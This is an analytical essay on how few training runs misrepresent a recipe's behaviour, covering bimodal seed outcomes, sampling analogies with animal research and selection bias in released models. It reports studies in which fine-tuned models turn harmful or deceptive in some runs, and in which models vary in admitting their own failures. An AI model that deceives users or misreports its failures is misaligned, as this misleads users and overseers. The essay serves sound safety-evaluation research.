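Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used enough runs to show the shape of the distribution. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did 80 runs at each proportion of questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. At 5%, most models were in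 the low cluster, and above 20%, none were. A model three times larger had no low cluster at 10%.

In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and a superficial one based on word order. On test sentences that distinguish the rules, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. These two peaks remained when the researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the correct text, so they are not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

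*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports how often a tiny model, with about 12,000 parameters, learns the general rule behind arithmetic problems instead of only memorising the examples. With 2,000 training examples, four of ten runs learned the rule for one type of problem and three of ten for another. With 3,000, all ten learned it for the first type and nine of ten for the second. Changing only the number of processor threads, which affects rounding, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but left the overall success rate about the same. As in the repeated pretraining runs of Chang and colleagues, a seed number doesn't determine which kind of model results.

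Two groups can also arise because of when training stopped. On an easier problem, all ten of Ootani's runs learned the rule, but the jump came anywhere between about 320 and 760 passes through the data. Stopping after 500 passes would have produced some models with the ability and some without it. Such a split depends on the length of training, and training for longer might remove it.

### Misalignment under one seed and not another

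Unwanted behaviour can also appear in some runs of a recipe and not in others. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds per model. They compared these with versions of the same models trained on secure code, using 240 prompts and a ten-point alignment scale.

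Two models became significantly misaligned under both seeds, three under only one, and the other seven under neither. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
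| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The three split results are weaker evidence of a difference in kind than they seem. All six of their effects point in the same direction, and a significance threshold can classify two runs differently even when their effects differ only modestly in size. A drop of 1.34 in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base under the first seed did not count as misalignment, while a smaller drop of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B did.

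The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds' effects were independent between models, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only one time in sixteen. The seed may have fixed something that the models shared, such as the order of the examples. The seven models that showed no effect also had only two seeds each, and two clean runs are compatible with misalignment in up to 78% of runs.

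Misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. For Qwen3-235B, however, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 under one seed and at step 12 under the other. A developer who judged step 20 safe from the first run and stopped the second run there would have got a misaligned model.

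Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found the widest differences between runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions, then measured how often the model admitted failure when it had failed. Across 20 runs from one starting model, the admission rate ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the admission rate ranged from 0% to 99%.

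A distribution with a single peak can have a wide range, but the spread on the second task comes close to ruling out a single peak. A single-peaked distribution between 0% and 100% can have a standard deviation of at most 33.3 points, which it reaches if a third of runs are exactly at one end and the rest are spread evenly over the whole range. The 20 runs had a standard deviation of 34.9 points. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely enough to rule out a single peak, but the usual assumption that runs cluster around an average is clearly wrong for this behaviour.

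Feng and colleagues attribute the variation to the reward, which leaves the behaviour largely undetermined. In a control experiment, they taught models to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to say it. After further training, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. Experiments with a few other model families did not show the large spread in admitting failure, but most of those experiments had only three runs each.

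### How often a few runs miss the minority

Suppose that a share $q$ of a recipe's runs show some behaviour, and that a test always detects it. The formula behind the bounds for tests that every run passes then gives the chance that $n$ independent runs all lack the behaviour:

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a behaviour appears in 20% of training runs, a team has a 0.8² = 64% chance of missing it with two runs and a 0.8³ = 51% chance with three.

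| Share of runs with the behaviour | Missed by 2 runs | Missed by 3 | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 30% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

In Ootani's pilot for one type of arithmetic problem, none of three runs learned the rule from 2,000 examples, but three of ten later runs did. If 30% of runs learn the rule, all three runs in a pilot will fail about a third of the time. Ootani also lists three conclusions from single runs that additional seeds overturned, including an apparent limit on what the model could learn.

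An imperfect test makes a miss more likely. If a behaviour occurs in 20% of training runs and the test detects it in only half of those, testing three runs will miss it 73% of the time. The detection rate could be much lower for a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger in the prompt.

Even when the behaviour turns up, researchers may discard the evidence. If 20% of training runs would show the behaviour, exactly one of three runs will show it 38% of the time. The team may then suspect a bug in the odd run and retrain. Laurens's two-out-of-three rule would also set that run's result aside. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what a typical monkey does, but in a safety evaluation the odd run may be the most important result.

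One odd run doesn't prove that a recipe has two kinds of runs. The hypothetical safety team's three models responded harmfully to 2%, 3% and 7% of prompts, so the gap between the upper two rates is four times the gap between the lower two. Three draws from a single normal distribution produce gaps at least that unequal 36% of the time.

### What the mean and standard deviation hide

Consider a recipe that produces two kinds of models. In 80% of runs the model responds harmfully to about 2% of prompts, and in 20% of runs to about 42%. The mean is

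$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 42 = 10\%,$$

and the standard deviation is $(42-2)\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}$ = 16 points. Both figures are correct, but no run has a rate anywhere near 10%. Someone who read "10%, plus or minus 16" would picture a spread of mediocre models, when the recipe actually makes good models and terrible ones.

With three runs, all three are good about half the time. They then score close to 2% with a tiny standard deviation, so the t-interval is a narrow band around 2% that excludes the recipe's true mean. If one run is bad, the interval extends from about −42% to 73%, which includes the true mean but is too wide to be useful. Across all possible samples, the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 48% of the time. Its width is also misleading, because the interval is narrowest when the sample has missed the bad runs.

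Even when runs differ in kind, a fourth run has at most a one-in-four chance of being worse than all of the first three, but it could be worse by 40 points.

A better summary gives the share of runs in each group and the average score within each group. Zhao and colleagues do this by separating the probability that a run succeeds from the average score of successful runs. In their grammar experiment, three-layer models clustered around 70% because each applied the rules inconsistently. A recipe that scored 100% in seven of every ten runs and 0% in the rest would have the same mean but need a different remedy. Estimating the shares takes many runs. Even with ten runs, four successes give a 95% interval of 12% to 74% for the share that succeed.

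Runs can give surprising results without falling into two groups. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes. Three reinforcement-learning runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant for that run. The mean of 0.029 describes none of them well, but the values are fairly evenly spaced, so a single broad distribution around zero explains them as well as two groups would.

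### Would testing the released model catch the bad runs?

A developer could reply that this matters little in practice, because nobody releases a model without testing it. If one run in five goes wrong, the developer will catch it in testing and train another.

The unstable Pythia runs support this reply, because anyone who looked at their loss curves or ordinary accuracy scores would have noticed them. Selection works best when the differences between runs are large and the test measures them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. With the error due to the finite test set removed, runs of the smaller model differed by only 0.21 points, and the 15% with the best validation scores were barely better than average on new questions. Runs of the larger model differed by 2.08 points, and their validation scores predicted their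 test scores better.

A test that measures something else can entirely miss a difference in kind between runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, for example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. A harder test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where a model that only compares words will wrongly predict an implication. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

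Later work suggests that the 100 models differ in kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words ended up in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with worse models between them.

Newer experiments show the same problem with ordinary measures. Across Zhao and colleagues' runs, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while that of multiple-choice performance had two. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, the share of puzzles a model solved was unrelated to how often it admitted failure. A developer who tested only puzzle-solving would have had no reason to prefer the run that admitted 90% of its failures to the one that admitted 26%. The ranking of runs halfway through training hardly predicted the final ranking, so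 testing early would not have helped.

If the test does measure the right behaviour, the reply rescues two claims. One is the claim about the released weights, which never depended on other runs. The other concerns the whole procedure of training a model, testing it and releasing it only if it passes. Let $m$ be the chance that a bad run passes, and suppose that good runs always pass. The share of bad models among those released is then

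$$\frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)}.$$

With $q$ at 20% and $m$ at 5%, testing cuts the share of bad models from 20% to 1.2%. With $m$ at 37%, the share is still 8.5%. To estimate $m$, a developer needs some bad runs to try the test on, and about half the time three runs will include none. The developer could instead train bad models deliberately, but these may be easier to catch than those that arise by chance.

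The reply fails for claims about the recipe itself. A paper reporting that a method produces honest models is written for people who will train their own, and some of them may not repeat its tests. The reply also fails when a researcher concludes from two clean runs that a kind of fine-tuning is harmless, because that conclusion covers all the runs others will do.

Whether a developer tests each model before deployment can also change which of two methods is better. Suppose the two-group recipe, which gives a harmful response rate of 2% in 80% of runs and 42% in the rest, is compared with a recipe that gives 5% in every run. The two-group recipe is better for a developer who tests every model and can afford to retrain, because even a short test on the right prompts distinguishes 2% from 42%, and getting a 2% model takes 1.25 attempts on average. It is far worse for someone who trains once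 and deploys the result untested, because its expected rate is 10%. A study with one run of each recipe would rank the two-group recipe first 80% of the time and would not show that the choice depends on testing.

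## Are training runs sampled in the way animals are?

Neuroscientists often model the brain with artificial neural networks, and many of their studies examine a single trained network. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested how much the results depend on which trained network is used. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture, images and training order, changing only the initial weights. Each classifier labelled between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly.

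The networks differed much more internally. The team showed each one the same 1,000 images and measured how differently its final layer responded to each pair, which gives about half a million distances per network. On average, two networks' distances shared only 44% of their variance (the squared correlation between them), about as low as for networks trained on entirely separate images of the same kinds of object. The networks arranged the ten categories similarly relative to one another (88% shared variance), but they differed in how they arranged single images within a category, which training to name the category does not determine.

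Mehrer and colleagues therefore propose that researchers treat networks like experimental participants and base their conclusions on groups of them. Researchers then have to say what population the networks represent. In this experiment, a program drew the initial weights from a specified distribution, so the ten networks are a random sample of the networks that this one setup can produce, but not of image classifiers in general. With a second architecture, the shared variance was 71%.

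Researchers can easily miscount the sample even when the population is clear. The 95% interval for the 44% figure is 42.9% to 45.5%, computed over 45 pairs of networks. Each network belongs to nine of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If the bootstrap resampled pairs as if they were independent, the interval is too narrow for a claim about new networks.

### The missing population

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what researchers can infer about other language models from a finding about one. Psychologists study a sample of people to learn about people in general. Cognitive science long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but critics could point that out because they knew which population the samples were supposed to represent. For language models, Trott finds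 no clear principles for what a representative sample would be. The existing models can't serve as one, since their makers had particular commercial or research aims and were not trying to cover the range of possible models.

Trott's own experiment uses arguably the simplest population available, different seeds of one architecture trained on the same data. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, looking for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding word. Attention heads are the components that let a model relate one word to others. The heads Trott looked for emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size. Their development curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. Their position was less regular, and in the smallest models they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

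The same runs thus support a general claim about when these heads appear, but hardly any claim about where. How far a result generalises depends on the property as well as the population. Similarly, runs of one recipe can have nearly the same average rate of refusal failures but fail on different prompts.

Neuroscientists also have to generalise across brains that all differ. Trott points out in a blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, that they do so by matching cells on features such as gene expression, connections and firing rate. Researchers who study language models have only begun to work out which features to match.

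### What makes runs easier to sample than monkeys

Laboratory macaques come from a few breeding colonies, and laboratories take the animals they can get rather than drawing them at random from all macaques. Clinical trials have the same weakness, because investigators choose hospitals for their expertise, costs and ability to recruit patients. Statisticians can still imagine an unlimited superpopulation and treat the patients as random draws from it. *Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019) quotes the statistician Lachin's view that, for a clinical trial, this model "becomes a matter of faith".

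A training team can sample its runs better than an animal lab can sample its animals. Seeds form a known list, often of about four billion numbers, and a program can pick three at random. The team can add more runs when its budget allows, and it can hold other conditions far more constant than any animal facility could. Fiorillo's defence of using two monkeys assumes that individuals vary little, and a team can check the equivalent assumption about runs by training thirty of them with a recipe that needs little compute.

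Many teams number their seeds upward from 0 or 42 instead of drawing them at random. This is usually harmless, because the random number generator scrambles the seed, and nobody can tell from the number 43 what kind of model it will produce. But if the team has already tuned its hyperparameters on one of the seeds, the run with that seed is no longer exchangeable with the others.

The seed also doesn't control all the chance in training. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs with the same seed differed almost as much as runs with different seeds. GPU rounding errors aren't drawn from a list, but neither are coin tosses, and probability works well for coin tosses because the process is stable and one toss doesn't influence the next. Both conditions are plausible for rounding errors when the code and the machines stay the same.

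### Where the comparison with animals fails

A training run belongs to a population only relative to a training recipe. People choose that recipe and decide what counts as changing it, whereas a macaque belongs to its species whatever the experimenter decides to study.

Training runs can stop being exchangeable without anyone noticing. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models, five on each of five kinds of text, to see which ones best predict human brain activity. The five seeds for each text were 42 to 46. With seed 42, the software joined documents together without a marker between them and then split off the held-out data. With the other four seeds, it split the documents first and marked where each one ended. A reader who knows this has a reason to set seed 42 apart, so the five runs are not strictly exchangeable. The difference may not matter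 for the result, but nobody can tell when only one of the five runs was prepared differently.

Teams also adjust the recipe after a bad run, so each run depends on the one before it. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, use a simulation to show how much this can matter. In the simulation, probation officers cite people for breaking the rules and become stricter after each citation. A person has a 50% chance of being cited if the previous person was cited, and a 10% chance otherwise. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct value is 5.8.

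In a second version, the officer compares each person with one of the previous four, picked at random. The correlation between neighbouring cases falls to about 0.12, which an analyst could easily overlook, yet the correct standard error rises to 6.2 points. With three training runs, no test could detect this kind of dependence, and an analyst could learn of it only from the team's records.

Runs can also start from the same model. Han's short-answer models were all fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, so they are a sample of what this fine-tuning does to that one model. Similarly, a study of cloned monkeys could show the effects of upbringing but not how much monkeys differ. Separate papers can have this problem too, because researchers keep fine-tuning the same few families of open models. Ten papers by ten teams may therefore contain far fewer than ten independent base models. Berk and Freedman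 make the same kind of complaint about meta-analyses, which combine studies by investigators who have similar training, read the same papers and apply to the same funders.

Finally, developers intervene while a run is in progress. If the loss spikes, as it did in two of the fifty Pythia runs, an engineer may go back to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run. This is harmless if the team fixes the rule in advance, because the rule is then part of the recipe. Parra's training program, for example, was set to keep the checkpoint with the best score on held-out text. When an engineer decides case by case, it is unclear which runs would have been kept, and so which population the remaining runs represent. Animal research has this problem too. In the memory experiment Dacey discusses, some chimpanzees began training but never reached the main test.

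### Three populations

Whether three runs form a sample depends on which of the following populations the claim is about.

| Population | Why the tested runs might represent it | Rough equivalent in animal research |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one exact recipe | The team drew the seeds at random, or chose them without knowing anything about them | Inbred mice from one supplier |
| Runs the developer would count as the same recipe | Someone judges that the remaining differences are unimportant | Macaques in other laboratories |
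| Future models | Someone argues that they will resemble current ones | Other species |

The usual formulas for three runs apply to the first population. Few people care about it for its own sake, because hardly anyone will train the exact recipe again. By the time a developer retrains, it may have updated a software library, moved to newer chips, removed some faulty documents and added recent ones, though it will probably still call the recipe the same.

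These small changes add a source of variation that repeated runs of one version cannot reveal. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance between versions of the recipe. For $k$ runs of a single version with $n$ prompts each, the variance of the average becomes

$$\sigma_v^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}.$$

In the invented example with harmful-response rates of 2%, 3% and 7%, the standard error for the exact recipe was 1.53 points. If versions of the recipe differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error for the broader population is 2.14. Twelve runs with 500 prompts each would have a standard error of 0.79 for the exact recipe but 1.70 for the broader population. More runs of the same version cannot bring the standard error for the broader population below 1.5. Spreading the runs over several versions would help, but the recipe would then no longer be constant.

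Small changes in training text can affect a model's behavior. Chang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lu and others in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their training text. After identical safety training, the branches refused differently.

There is no formula for generalizing to future models, because runs of one recipe provide no information about how recipes differ. Earlier generations can provide some evidence, but each one is usually a single run of its own recipe, and developers change recipes precisely to make the next model different. An inference to future models may still be good, but it has to rest on reasons to think the relevant mechanism will persist, and the standard error of three runs has little bearing on that.

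### Releasing the best of three

Suppose that a recipe produces harmful-response rates with an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points, roughly following a normal distribution. A company trains three models, releases the safest and doesn't mention the others. The lowest of three draws lies on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the released model's expected rate is

$$4 - 0.85 \times 2.6 = 1.8\%.$$

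An outsider who tests the released weights on 2,000 fresh prompts will get an accurate result for those weights, but it will typically be less than half the true figure for the recipe. If another company follows the recipe once, the chance that its model is worse than the released one is three in four, because the new run and the three original runs are equally likely to be the best. If the released model is the best of $k$ runs, the chance is $k/(k+1)$.

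The same problem affects comparisons between developers. If two companies use identical recipes, and one releases its only run while the other releases the safest of three, the second company's model will be safer 75% of the time. A reader could easily attribute the difference to a better training method.

Collecting more releases makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst gathers three released models, each the best of three runs. Their expected average is still 1.8%, and they vary only three quarters as much as ordinary runs. The usual 95% interval contains the recipe's true mean roughly 80% of the time. With ten such releases, that falls to about 11%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

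The bias depends on what the company selected for. If it picked the model with the best coding scores, the released model can be treated as a random draw with respect to refusal, provided that coding ability is as unrelated to refusal as puzzle-solving was to admitting failure in Feng and colleagues' runs.

The company could also include selection in the recipe by defining it as "train three models and release the safest". The released model is then a fair draw from the population of models that this procedure would release. But the three training runs now provide only one observation of the procedure, so its variability is unknown. Publishing all three rates would be more informative, because readers could then draw conclusions about single runs as well.

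### Random sampling as a fact

Statisticians disagree about what justifies generalising from the units tested. Berk and Freedman, who take the strictest view, treat random sampling as a factual claim about how the data came about, and hold that standard errors and p-values depend on that claim being true. In their example, a shelter for abused women can count the residents who want a restraining order and plan for those residents without any statistical inference. A company that tests the exact weights it will deploy is in much the same position, except that it still samples prompts.

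To generalise to other shelters, researchers need a population and a reason to think that the residents are like a random sample of it. They often treat the data as a sample from all the residents that the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman object that such a population has no existence of its own, and that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They allow an exception when researchers can specify the process that generated the data and explain why it would work like random sampling.

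Nobody can do this convincingly for a shelter, but a training team that draws its seeds at random, fixes the recipe beforehand and reports every run can come close. On this strict view, two or three such runs support the usual conclusions about the exact recipe, including the guarantee that at least 22% of its runs are safe if both of two runs pass, or at least 37% if all three of three pass. Anyone willing to assume a normal distribution can also use the t-interval. These conclusions don't extend to slightly different recipes or to future models, where Berk and Freedman's objection applies in full.

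Sampling three units at random does not make them informative, and Parra's study includes an unusually clean example. To find out what training contributes, Parra compared five models trained on children's stories with three networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. No one had tuned, repaired or selected these three. The trained models scored higher on two benchmarks of brain activity, by an average of 0.057 on one and 0.051 on the other. Every trained model beat every untrained one, which would happen by chance 3.6% of the time. But because Parra treated the three untrained networks as a sample, the t-tests had 2.3 and 3.4 degrees of freedom, and neither difference remained significant after correction for the study's twelve tests.

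Another comparison used one model for each of four programming-related texts. Parra says the result describes "four fixed checkpoints" and does not generalise over code languages. So it can be reasonable to assume sampling for one part of a study and not for another.

Berk and Freedman mainly advise researchers to repeat a study instead of calculating what would happen if someone did. This advice suits training runs better than most of the social research they criticise. A team can publish a prediction interval from its first three runs, then train a fourth and check whether its result falls inside. The interval is so wide that one result inside it would not prove much, but one outside would be a good reason to look for something that had changed.

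### Exchangeability as a judgement

On a more permissive view, the analyst only has to judge that nothing known in advance distinguishes the runs, even if no one drew them from a population. According to the course notes *Mixed models intro.notes*, treating something as a random effect means treating its levels as interchangeable with respect to the scientific hypothesis. Seeds fit this description well because the labels 43 and 44 have no meaning that might explain a difference in results, unlike learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01.

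A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to sampling. If runs either pass or fail a test, and an unlimited series of them would be exchangeable, then the analyst must treat them as if each passed independently with the same unknown probability. That probability plays the part of the population. The analyst needs a prior for it, and someone who considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely will conclude after $k$ straight passes that the next run passes with probability

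$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{k+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^k\,dp} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}.$$

This gives 75% after two passes and 80% after three. These figures are higher than the guarantees of 22% and 37% because they average over all possible shares of safe runs, whereas the guarantees use the lowest share that is plausible given the data. They also depend on the prior. Someone who expects most recipes to be either very reliable or very unreliable might use a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1. One standard prior of this kind gives 83% after two passes and 88% after three.

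An analyst can also extend exchangeability to the second population, for example by judging that a new software library makes no difference to refusal. No random draw supports that judgement, so it is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of training. It is hardly ever credible for future models, because analysts know in advance of many ways in which they differ from current models.

Whether runs can be treated as exchangeable depends on what the person judging them knows, so a developer and an outsider can disagree without either making a mistake. An outsider who knows nothing about how a company chose its model may regard it as exchangeable with the next run, but a developer who knows that it was the best of three cannot. The outsider also has to give up the assumption after learning about the selection. A claim based on exchangeability is therefore weak when the person making it knows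 little about how the runs came about.

Sometimes runs are exchangeable only within groups, such as the models in the Greek study that shared a version of the training data. Two or three runs are too few to divide into groups.

### Random effects as a modelling device

On a third view, random effects need no population. Miller (2019), in *Bayesian views of generalized additive modelling*, discusses fitting flexible curves to data. Treating a curve's coefficients as random effects keeps the curve from wiggling too much, although no one sampled the coefficients. Miller quotes Hodges and Clayton, who describe the levels of such an effect as "not draws from a population because there is no population". They call these "new" random effects and use "old" for those that do represent sampling.

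*Pseudo-Bayesian unit level modeling for small area estimation under informative sampling* (2023) applies the distinction to surveys that estimate a quantity for every area on a fixed list. No other areas exist, but random effects still help by pulling uncertain estimates toward the overall average. The article also counts effects as new-style when they are draws from a distribution but no more can be drawn. A very expensive pretraining run comes close to this case, because its developer could in principle repeat it but almost certainly won't.

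For safety tests, the device rarely changes much. The amount of shrinkage depends on the between-run variance and on the testing error for one run:

$$\text{new estimate} = \bar{y} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}\,(y_i - \bar{y}).$$

With 2,000 prompts per run, the fraction in the invented example is 6.81/7, or 0.97, so the worst run's rate moves from 7% to 6.9%. If the same three rates had come from only 100 prompts each, the estimated between-run variance would be 3.2 and the fraction 0.46, and the worst run's rate would move to 5.4%. With so few runs, though, the estimated between-run variance is little more than a guess, so the right amount of shrinkage is also uncertain.

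Used this way, random effects improve the estimates for the tested runs but don't support claims about any others. However, statistical software produces the same recipe mean, between-run variance and interval whatever the analyst intended, and a reader may take them for facts about a population that the analyst never assumed. Gelman's article includes the view that the logic of the calculation is the same whether an experimenter sampled the levels or chose them deliberately. That is right about the calculation, but a claim about the next run also needs a reason to expect that run to resemble the tested ones.

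Randomising is another way to compare two recipes without relying on a population. The team prepares six slots, each with its own seed and machine, and assigns three at random to each recipe. It can then test whether the choice of recipe made any difference in those six slots, without assuming anything about where the slots came from. The test has low power. As with the permutation test on Han's runs, three runs per recipe cannot give a significant result at the 5% level.

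### Why the sample stays small

Training teams can repeat runs at will, but they often stop at two or three. For pretraining, the main reason is the amount of compute each run takes. The project with 7-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues cite used about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. The following table shows how many GPU-hours repeated runs would take at that rate, assuming every run passes a perfect test.

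| Runs | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Share of runs that could still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15 hours | 95% |
| 3 | 45,000 | 2 days | 63% |
| 10 | 150,000 | 6 days | 26% |
| 29 | 435,000 | 18 days | 10% |
| 299 | 4.5 million | 6 months | 1% |

Models of this size are small by current standards. A developer with enough computing power to train its largest model ten times would usually rather train one better model, because customers can use only one at a time and the other nine would serve mainly to measure variation. Neuroscientists face a similar trade-off, but a second monkey costs about as much for a simple experiment as for an ambitious one. The cost of a second training run grows with the model, so developers are least able to afford repeat runs of the largest models, whose safety matters most.

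High cost also makes it harder to treat the few existing runs as a sample. If an experiment is cheap, a team can leave a bad run alone and report it with the others. When a run occupies a large cluster for weeks, engineers have good reason to watch it closely and intervene if something looks wrong. The most expensive runs are therefore likely to be both the fewest and the least like independent draws.

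Cost is a weaker excuse for using only a few runs in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Ten separate runs of Chang and colleagues' safety training on one base model would cost less than half as much as one of their pretraining runs. Those ten runs would be a good sample for a claim about fine-tuning that base model, which is often the first claim a paper on a safety method needs to support.
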